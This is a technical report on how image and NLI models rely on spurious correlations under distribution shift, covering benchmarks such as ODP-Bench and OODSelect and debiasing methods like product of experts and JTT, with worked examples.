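Including the falling line, they distinguish five patterns. DomainNet, in the last row, is a collection of objects drawn or photographed in six styles.

| Pattern | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Work on ordinary accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. |
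| Vertical line | PACS sketches to photographs | Several rules fit the ID data equally well but differ under shift. Choosing between them takes extra information, such as data from several environments. |
| No clear trend | One Terra Incognita camera location to another | The problem is the same as with a vertical line, but ID accuracy varies too, perhaps because the task is harder to learn. |
| Falling line | Camelyon17 | ERM favours features that do harm under shift, so the best OOD model has less than the best ID accuracy. |
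| Low horizontal line | DomainNet infographics to quick drawings | Nothing useful transfers, and the model needs much more knowledge of the task. |

Teney and colleagues suggest informally that, as the shift grows, the pattern tends to go from a rising line to a vertical line, then to no trend, a falling line and finally a low horizontal line. In the two-feature example, the line changes direction when the reliability of the spurious feature drops below 80%, the reliability of the core feature. The size of a shift therefore matters less than whether it makes the shortcut less reliable than the rule that would replace it. A developer without labelled OOD data cannot tell which of the five patterns applies.

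### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate how models will do on new data using only unlabelled inputs. A hospital could use one to choose between classifiers before its doctors had labelled any of its scans. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 out-of-distribution datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared a method's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

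The table gives the rank correlations for the four methods with the best overall results. The first counts the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The second uses agreement between models. When accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to accuracy on familiar data, agreement often shows a linear relationship too. The third checks whether an answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. The last compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the validation data.

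| OOD test set | Confidence | Agreement | Stability | Label mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

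On the last three datasets, the OOD test set is a single group of examples in which a spurious correlation does not hold. Only one of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on Waterbirds, a different one did on CheXpert, and none did on CelebA. The method that scored 0.83 on Waterbirds scored −0.75 on CheXpert, so a developer could not have relied on it.

Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may classify a blond man as dark-haired with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence then overestimates how accurate the model is.

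Another possible cause of the failure is that each of these test sets contains only one class. To check this, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods one class at a time to PACS, which has no strong spurious correlation separating its groups. The average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so testing on a single class does not by itself explain the failure. The comparison is indirect because PACS differs from the three datasets in other ways, but it supports their conclusion that spurious correlations play a key role.

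*ALSA* (2025), which proposes another method of this kind, acknowledges that every such estimate depends on assumptions about the shift and that no method can be reliable under all shifts. Unlabelled scans from a new hospital can show that the images look different, but not whether a feature the model relies on still correlates with the disease.

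## Can a good average under shift hide failures?

Average accuracy on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set can rise while accuracy on part of the set falls. Suppose a researcher tests three models on 1,000 OOD images, of which 800 belong to one group and 200 to another. Nobody has recorded the groups, so the researcher sees only the in-distribution (ID) accuracies and the averages in the last column.

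| Model | ID accuracy | OOD, group of 800 | OOD, group of 200 | OOD, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Average OOD accuracy rises ten points with each ten-point gain in ID accuracy, so the three models lie exactly on a line. Model C has the highest ID accuracy and the highest average OOD accuracy, but it is the least accurate of the three on the smaller group, which makes up a fifth of the images. It may have learned a shortcut that works only for the larger group.

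Teney and colleagues compared a wider range of models and found that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy sometimes falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern within benchmarks where the two accuracies rise together overall. Their method, OODSelect, searches for OOD examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It uses the examples' class labels but no group labels.

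### How OODSelect works

The method has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters, and measure each model's ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on every OOD example, and record a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy across the models.
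4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

A computer cannot try every possible subset in step 3. The researchers instead give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

Here corr is the Pearson correlation (from −1 to 1), computed on probit-scaled accuracies. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search changes only which OOD examples count, not the models or their ID accuracies.

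An example lowers the correlation if weaker models classify it correctly and stronger models do not. An example that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, barely affects the correlation because it changes all the accuracies in the same way.

In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose together on the complete OOD sets, but not on every subset. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a clearly negative correlation between the two. They treated correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

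| Dataset | OOD data | Models | OOD examples | Largest subset | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital's scans | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |
| CivilComments | Comments about other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tissue slides | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
| VLCS | Photographs from another dataset | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
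| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tissue slides | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
| Terra Incognita | Photographs from another location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models predict whether a scan shows any abnormality. They were trained on four public collections, and the OOD scans came from a fifth. For this dataset, the researchers compared the subsets selected by OODSelect with random subsets and with the scans the models misclassified most often.

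| Scans in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The ranking of the models was almost perfectly reversed on 30,000 scans, about 42% of the set. The effect was small on PACS. The correlation was 0.81 on the full set and already about zero on a subset with 60% of the sketches.

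### What the size of a subset means

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Such a subset can include many examples on which the models do not differ, so the figure does not establish that models that are better on average lose accuracy on up to three quarters of patients.

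Suppose that in the group of 800 images, models B and C from the opening table correctly classify all 480 that A gets right, and A and B misclassify all 80 that C gets wrong. All three models then have the same result on these 560 images. Adding the 560 to the group of 200 gives a subset of 760, on which A scores 78.9%, B 76.3% and C 73.7%. The ranking is reversed on this subset, which contains 76% of the OOD images, although the group where the better models do worse contains only 20% of them.

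The gap between A and C also shrinks, from 20 points on the 200 images to about five on the 760, while the correlation stays close to −1. A correlation near −1 means that the points lie close to a falling line, however steep. For the 55,000 X-rays the correlation was only −0.46, so the model with the best ID accuracy isn't necessarily the worst on that subset.

### Would such a search always succeed?

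One objection is that a search for negative correlation will find it by chance. Suppose ten models guess at random on 50,000 examples with two classes. On any given example, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the five models with the lowest ID accuracy are right and the other five are wrong. About 49 examples would fit this pattern, and on them the weaker models would score 100% and the stronger ones 0%.

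This result would not hold for new models, which would get about half of the 49 examples right whatever their ID accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore searched with 60% of their models, chose the search settings with another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. The negative correlations persisted in this last group, and chance alone would not explain that.

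A random split can still put close relatives, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides. The researchers repeated the experiment with each architecture family, such as the ResNets, used only in the search or only in the final test. The correlations weakened, but the conclusion stayed the same. The researchers illustrate this check with the chest X-rays, where the original effect was strongest. They suggest that different architectures may learn different spurious correlations or use the same ones differently.

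Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, so a smaller sample does not reverse the ranking by itself. Picking unfamiliar-looking images does not reverse it by itself either. The correlation often stayed positive when the researchers chose the OOD images furthest from the training images, as measured by the CLIP model's internal representations.

Comparing OODSelect's subsets with the most often misclassified examples tests whether the method merely finds difficult or wrongly labelled ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe the correlations on the misclassified examples as near zero, which is true of many subsets. But the correlation on the 7,500 hardest X-rays was −0.44, too strong to count as weak by the researchers' own threshold. Difficulty may therefore contribute to the X-ray result, although OODSelect reached −0.98 with the same number of scans.

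Wrong labels can reverse a ranking of models even when none of them relies on a shortcut. If a healthy patient's scan is labelled "abnormal", a model that correctly recognises healthy lungs is marked wrong, while a weaker model may be marked right because it misread the scan. Better models would therefore score lower on a set of such scans.

All of these checks test new models on the same OOD examples. They show that models with lower ID accuracy consistently do better on the selected examples, but not that a new batch of scans from the same hospital would contain a similar group. To test that, researchers would need a rule for identifying such examples without first running hundreds of models on them.

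### Do the subsets have anything in common?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues call the subsets semantically coherent, meaning that their members share recognisable properties. Part of their evidence is that independently selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would. This overlap shows that the search is stable, but it does not identify a shared property.

The X-rays come with patient information, which allows a more direct check. A label for less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of a selected subset and 61% of the full OOD set. The share of scans with no abnormality was nearly the same, at 39% and 38%. The researchers also found statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences suggest where to look for a shortcut, but a seven-point difference in one label is too small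 to define the subset.

For three sets of ordinary images, the researchers used a chain of AI models to caption the images, propose descriptions of the selected ones, and rank the proposals. Some descriptions of the Terra Incognita subset, such as frost, motion blur and glare, are plausible for wildlife cameras. Some descriptions of the other subsets are implausible. The PACS subset consists of sketches, yet one of its descriptions is "extreme weather conditions", and the descriptions of VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, include X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure gave inconsistent results. They add that models can use features people cannot see, so some subsets may be impossible to describe in words.

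OODSelect can therefore find evidence of a failure without identifying its cause. It is also better suited to auditing a benchmark than to checking a single model before use, because it needs labelled OOD data and hundreds of trained models. The researchers have published their subsets so that others can score new models on them.

### Vision-language models on the same subsets

The researchers also tested vision-language models zero-shot, that is, without training them on the task. On the selected subsets, models with higher ID accuracy also did better on the OOD examples. The weakest correlations they report are 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

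Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not interpret this as robustness. The vision-language models were not trained specifically on the ID data, so both sets may be OOD for them. Or both may have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public. In either case, the comparison doesn't test whether a correlation learned from one set fails on the other.

The result suggests that the reversal comes from training on the ID data rather than from wrong labels. If most examples in a subset were mislabeled, better vision-language models should also have scored lower on it, but they scored higher. This inference is safer for photographs than for X-rays and tissue slides, where a zero-shot model's accuracy may mostly reflect which of two answers it tends to give.

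### When can a benchmark reveal a shortcut?

OODSelect looks for failures that an average hides. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues asked how a shift must change the data for the average itself to reveal a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a research institute's account of their work, gives the example of a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the positive scans in its training data showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients. Testing on scans from a second hospital would not expose this if most of its positive scans also showed a tube.

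The researchers call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its OOD test. On a well-specified benchmark, using the spurious correlation lowers OOD accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) had already identified one condition that achieves this. In the OOD data, the spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough compared with its noise.

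A small model shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the ID data, a core feature and a spurious feature each equal Y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the OOD data, the spurious feature changes to ρ · Y plus noise with a standard deviation of τ. A classifier adds the core feature to w times the spurious one and answers with the sign of the sum. Its OOD accuracy is

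Φ((1 + wρ) / √(1 + w²τ²))

where Φ, as before, is the inverse of the probit. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) would choose w = 1, because the two features are equally informative in the ID data. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature has w = 0.

| Spurious feature in the test data | ρ | τ | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 1 | 84% | 92% |
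| Half the signal | 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 86% |
| A quarter of the signal | 0.25 | 1 | 84% | 81% |
| No signal | 0 | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| Full signal, twice the noise | 1 | 2 | 84% | 81% |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 84% | 50% |

Using both features is no longer an advantage when ρ is below about 0.41 or, with the signal unchanged, when τ is above about 1.73. Halving the signal lowers the ERM model's score by more than six points, but the model still beats the one that uses only the core feature.

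The same formula shows why accuracy on the line should disappear on a well-specified benchmark. Take a series of models with w increasing from 0 to 1, so that ID accuracy rises from 84% to 92%. If the spurious signal vanishes in the OOD data, OOD accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, and the points form a downward-sloping line. If a quarter of the signal remains, OOD accuracy rises to 85% and then falls to 81%. The two accuracies don't rise together across the whole series in either case. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features.

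Applying the result to a real benchmark takes care, because the models in the series differ only in how much they use the spurious feature, while real models also differ in how well they have learned the core one. That second difference can raise both accuracies together and hide a harmful shortcut, as differences between frozen networks hid the falling lines on Camelyon17. A missing line also does not prove that a benchmark is well specified, since Sanyal and colleagues found that label errors can make a line fall too.

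### The audit and its recommendations

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS suites and listed only a few as well specified. According to Stanford HAI, they also applied their framework to CivilComments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as images.

Some synthetic datasets, such as Spawrious and the version of Colored MNIST with reversed test colours, are built to meet the reversal condition. But researchers choose the spurious feature in these datasets, so good results on them may not carry over to correlations that arise naturally.

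Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to get shifts that are both realistic and strong enough. A pandemic can abruptly change which patients have chest X-rays and why, breaking links between a diagnosis and incidental features of the scans. They also advise researchers to prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and select models using tests that resemble the intended use.

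Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues offer their OODSelect subsets as another source of well-specified tests. Under the theorem, a shift that meets the conditions will not show accuracy on the line. But OODSelect chooses examples to make the line disappear, so the line's absence cannot confirm that a spurious correlation was responsible.

A gain on such a subset can also be misleading. In the opening example, replacing model C with model A raises accuracy on the group of 200 from 40% to 60%, but lowers the overall average from 80% to 60%. The researchers recommend that new methods improve both average and subset accuracy, which would rule out such gains.

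### Is a correlation that holds on average still spurious?

Some researchers see no need to look beyond average accuracy. They argue that a correlation that still helps on average after a real shift is not spurious in practice, a view that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues associate with Wenzel and colleagues. Model C gives 200 more correct answers than model A on the 1,000 images. If all errors are equally serious and future data have a similar mix, a developer should choose C. C would stay ahead until the smaller group grew from 20% to 60% of the data, at which point all three models would score 60%.

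Evidence from tabular data supports the same conclusion. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by Nastl and Hardt that compared models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome with models that use every available feature. The models with every feature consistently did better under shift, which seems to count against the idea that causal features are the safest to rely on.

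Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps, which cover income, public health insurance and voting. For many of the non-causal features, the relationship with the outcome had hardly changed across the shift, so those features remained useful. The relationship had changed a lot for several supposedly causal features, perhaps because of unmeasured factors or because the original study had misclassified them.

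They then generated artificial data with the equation

y = a · x + s · (b · r) + noise

where x is a causal feature and r is a set of non-causal ones. The training data had s = 1. When the test data also had s = 1, the model with all the features predicted y better. When s was −1, the model with only x did better. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that a non-causal relationship may be stable across all the environments in a study without being stable in every possible one.

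*Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that researchers have found ERM hard to beat mainly on datasets with covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relationship between input and label does not. Under posterior drift, where that relationship differs between domains, models that also received information about the domain did better than ERM trained on the pooled data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply differently to the argument from averages. A correlation between gender and occupation, for example, may appear in both training and test data because the same social patterns produced both. A recommendation system that uses it can do well on average and still make poor recommendations to people who do not fit the pattern. This reply partly changes the meaning of "spurious", from a correlation that fails on new data to one that harms a particular group. The two sides can therefore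 agree on every score and still disagree about whether the correlation is a problem.

A hospital choosing between models A and C needs to know who is in the smaller group, how serious the errors are and how common such patients will be. Average accuracy shows none of this. If the hospital knows the groups, it can report worst-group accuracy, but a good score on familiar data may not carry over to shifted data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the link between an example's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on in-distribution data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The similarity between the source-label links in the training and test data predicted the latter better.

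## Can training make a model robust without being told the correlation?

A developer may know that a classifier fails on shifted data without knowing which correlation causes the failure. Several training methods are designed to prevent such failures without a description of the correlation. Inputs and labels alone cannot show which features will still predict the label when the data shifts, so each method has to add an assumption.

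One family of methods assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended rule. If so, a small or briefly trained model will rely mostly on shortcuts, and its mistakes will show where those shortcuts fail. The other family assumes that the data come from several environments and that spurious correlations vary across environments while core features keep the same link to the label.

### Product of experts

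The first family grew out of methods for known correlations. In those earlier methods, developers train a biased model that can use only the suspected shortcut. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, its input may be only the hypothesis, or only the proportion of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2020), specify biases this way and use the biased models' predictions to adjust the main model's loss.

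In a product of experts, the main model trains in combination with the biased model. Suppose the main model gives class k the probability mₖ and the biased model gives it bₖ. The combined prediction multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pₖ = mₖ · bₖ / (m₁ · b₁ + … + m_K · b_K)

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the method adds the biased model's log-probabilities to the main model's. Training minimises −ln p_c, where c is the correct class. Written out, this is

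loss = −ln m_c − ln b_c + ln(m₁ · b₁ + … + m_K · b_K)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term is constant if the developers freeze the biased model before training the main one. The third term is smaller when the main model puts its probability on classes that have low probability under the biased model.

The gradient measures how strongly each example affects the main model. Slightly increasing the model's raw score for the correct class lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p_c, compared with 1 − m_c in ordinary training. If an example has two classes and the main model is undecided between them, m_c = 0.5.

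| Biased model's probability for the correct class | Combined probability | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No biased model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An example that the biased model gets badly wrong produces nine times as large a gradient as an example that it gets confidently right does. The gradient also shrinks more slowly than in ordinary training. When the main model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient is 0.1 in ordinary training but 0.5 on an example where the biased model gives that class a probability of 0.1.

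After training, developers discard the biased model and use the main model alone. In the two-feature example from the start of the report, the best in-distribution (ID) prediction has log-odds of 1.39 · C + 2.94 · S, where C is the core feature and S is the spurious one. The main model learns whatever part of this sum the biased model leaves out.

| Log-odds from the biased model | Log-odds the main model learns | Main model's ID accuracy | Accuracy when S agrees with the label only 5% of the time |
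|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 · S | 1.39 · C | 80% | 80% |
| 1.39 · C | 2.94 · S | 95% | 5% |
| 1.39 · C + 2.94 · S | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.60 · S (overconfident) | 1.39 · C − 1.65 · S | 5% | 95% |

The method works as intended in the first row. If the biased model learns the core feature instead, the main model learns the shortcut. If the biased model learns both features, nothing is left for the main model to learn. In the last row, the biased model relies on the core feature but treats it as 99% reliable when it is only 95% reliable. The main model corrects for this by learning the shortcut in reverse, so it would look extremely robust on a reversed test set but be almost useless on ordinary data.

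### Biased models that nobody designed

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, replaced the hand-designed biased model with a weak one. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, giving it complete sentence pairs and no information about word overlap or negation. They then used it in a product of experts with a BERT model of 110 million parameters.

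To see what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers sorted 1,000 training pairs that it had confidently misclassified. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. It had therefore learned the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset. It also seemed to associate negative words such as "dull" with contradiction, which the researchers had not been looking for.

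The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI and on the two halves of HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. The overall HANS score is the average of the halves.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
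| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

Training with a product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailment pairs, where the overlap shortcut fails, but lowered it by 17 points on the entailment pairs, where the shortcut works. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. Adding the ordinary loss back with a smaller weight recovered most of the lost accuracy on MultiNLI and on the entailment pairs, but removed about half of the gain on the non-entailment pairs.

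The method depends on the biased model being weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues used a biased model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailment half of HANS, 3% on the entailment half and 28% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33%. These scores resemble those of the reversed shortcut in the table above, yet anyone selecting on the non-entailment half alone would have chosen this model as the best. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger biased model gets most training examples confidently right, so the main model learns mostly from the few that remain.

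In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) relied on short training instead of a small network. They first tested whether a large model learns shortcuts early. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MultiNLI training pairs and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. They then tracked BERT's accuracy on two test sets, one where the number always matched the right label and one where it always matched a wrong one. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on the first and almost 0% on the second, so it was relying almost entirely on the number, even though 70% of its training pairs had none.

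A model stopped this early predicts with little confidence, which gives the main model a weak signal. The researchers therefore trained a copy of BERT for three epochs on only 2,000 MultiNLI pairs, then applied it to the rest of the training data. Without using HANS or any other challenge set, they chose the number of pairs and epochs so that this shallow model would be right on about 60% to 70% of unseen training pairs and highly confident on over 90% of them.

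They tried the shallow model in three existing debiasing methods and compared it with a biased model designed for word overlap. The first method was the product of experts. The second multiplies each example's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct class. The third, confidence regularisation, comes from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020). It trains the main model to imitate an ordinary model's probabilities, but flattens them on examples that the biased model gets right. The main model therefore still learns from those examples without becoming overconfident.

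| Method | HANS, designed for word overlap | HANS, shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% |

Ordinary BERT scored 61.5%. Using the shallow model raised that score by nearly as much as using a description of the shortcut, but the product of experts lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%.

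HANS tests only one shortcut, so the models trained with confidence regularisation were also tested on four other NLI datasets. The version designed for word overlap improved on two and did slightly worse on the other two. The version with the shallow model improved on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These gains are better evidence of general robustness than the gain on HANS, but they are much smaller.

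The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. On PAWS, where most pairs use the same words but differ in meaning, the product of experts with a shallow model raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.4. But F1 for paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 44.1 on PAWS and from 87.9 to 77.4 on the original Quora data. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 82 for non-paraphrases on PAWS, so this gain alone doesn't show that the model has learned to use word order.

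### When do models learn the shortcut first?

These methods assume that a biased model learns the spurious feature before the core one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports this pattern in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on Waterbirds. When the birds were separated from their backgrounds, the network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

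They also derived a condition for this behaviour in a simplified model of very wide networks. Let α be the share of training examples that follow the spurious correlation, and let βₛ and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The spurious feature dominates early training if

βₛ · (2α − 1) > β_c

Early in training, examples that follow the correlation have an expected loss below ln 2, the loss of an undecided two-class model, while examples that break the correlation have a higher loss. The loss therefore separates the two groups without group labels.

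To dominate early training, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature if 95% of examples follow the correlation, but five times as strong if 60% do. A weak or subtle correlation may therefore do harm under distribution shift without dominating early training, and a method that relies on early mistakes could miss it. A developer cannot check whether a dataset meets this condition without knowing which feature is spurious and which is core.

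### Giving the mistakes more weight

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first model's mistakes more directly. It trains an ordinary model, often for only a few epochs, and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a second model with the loss

(sum of ℓ over the other examples) + λ · (sum of ℓ over the error set)

where λ is a number greater than 1. Counting each mistake λ times changes the correlations in the training data. In the two-feature example, a first model that follows S misclassifies the 5% of examples where S disagrees with the label.

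| λ | How often S agrees with the label, after weighting | How often C does | What the second model follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | S |
| 5 | 79% | 80% | C |
| 19 | 50% | 80% | C |
| 100 | 16% | 80% | The opposite of S |

The second model follows the core feature when λ is between 4.75 and 76. Below that range it still uses the shortcut, and above it the weighted data contain a strong correlation in the opposite direction. This range depends on how reliable S is, which the developer does not know. Developers have usually chosen settings like λ with group-labelled validation data.

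The weights in JTT stay fixed during the second round. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, let them change as the model improves. A small auxiliary network assigns a weight g(xᵢ, yᵢ) to each training example. The main model, called the learner, adjusts its parameters to lower the weighted loss, while the auxiliary adjusts its own to raise it:

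minimise over the learner, maximise over the auxiliary: g(x₁, y₁) · ℓ₁ + … + g(xₙ, yₙ) · ℓₙ

The auxiliary raises the total by giving more weight to examples with a high loss. The learner first trains normally for three epochs to pick up the shortcuts, so that the examples where the shortcuts fail have the highest losses. The researchers rescaled the auxiliary's weights to average 1 within each batch and added 1 to every weight, so that easy examples still count in training.

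With this method, BERT's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.8% on HANS and from 36.0% to 53.7% on PAWS. It fell from 84.4% to 83.6% on MultiNLI and from 90.8% to 87.9% on the Quora data. The HANS score was higher than those published for the product of experts with TinyBERT (67.9%) and for Utama and colleagues' self-debiasing method (69.7%). Inverting the learned weights, so that easy examples counted most, reduced HANS accuracy to 59.6%, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered and not just the extra training.

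The gains were much smaller on tests not aimed at a known shortcut. Korakakis and Vlachos trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on seven other datasets. Compared with ordinary training, the minimax method raised the score by about five points on one dataset and three on another, and changed it by less than one point on the other five. They acknowledge that the shortcuts in their main datasets are already well known, and that the method needs testing on datasets with different shortcuts.

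### JTT and product of experts on HANS

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the training settings differ. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained models on MultiNLI with several methods under one protocol, using three random seeds for each method. The table shows the BERT results for three of these methods. The middle columns give accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

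| Method | Given a bias? | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | No | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| JTT | No | 34.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Product of experts | Yes | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |

The product of experts has the highest overall score, but it also used more information. Ravuru and Srivastava built its biased model from nine text patterns that their software had found in MultiNLI, including three measures of word overlap. No person had to name the patterns, but the training method still had a description of the correlation that HANS tests. JTT used only the mistakes of an ERM model. The 5.6-point difference therefore doesn't show that a product of experts would do better than JTT without such a description.

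The difference comes mainly from the entailment pairs, where JTT made more mistakes. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, the two methods did about equally well, with JTT scoring 31% and the product of experts 33%, averaged over the three columns. Each half of HANS counts equally, so the overall scores imply that JTT got about 85% of the entailment pairs right and the product of experts about 95%. The paper puts both above 97%, which does not fit its other figures.

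JTT also did worse on SNLI, which comes from another source, scoring 75.4% compared with 80.1% for ERM and 80.2% for the product of experts. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training. JTT lowered that score by two points, while the product of experts raised it to 78.0%. JTT is also hard to use when the first model makes few mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their experiments on toxic comments because the ERM model's error rate was only about 3%.

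### When a mistake is not a counterexample

A biased model's mistakes include counterexamples to a shortcut, examples that are hard for any model, and mislabeled examples. A method that focuses on mistakes treats all three alike.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 200 break a shortcut and 300 others have wrong labels. A first model follows the shortcut, and its predictions differ from the labels on all 500. If JTT counts each of these 20 times when training the second model, the mislabelled examples go from 3% of the training weight to 31%, while the true counterexamples make up only 21%. Sanyal and colleagues found with satellite images that fitting wrong labels can by itself reduce a network's accuracy under distribution shift.

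Korakakis and Vlachos name this as a limitation of their method. One of their most heavily weighted examples pairs the premise "Some people do I know" with the hypothesis "I do know some people". MultiNLI labels the pair neutral, although the premise appears to entail the hypothesis. The auxiliary network gave it more weight than several correctly labelled pairs that break the overlap shortcut.

Annotators also disagree more about the examples that seem to break a shortcut. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), sorted SNLI pairs by whether a model that saw only the hypothesis got them confidently right or confidently wrong. Annotators agreed much less on the pairs the model got wrong. Low accuracy on such pairs may therefore partly reflect unclear labels, which no training method could fix.

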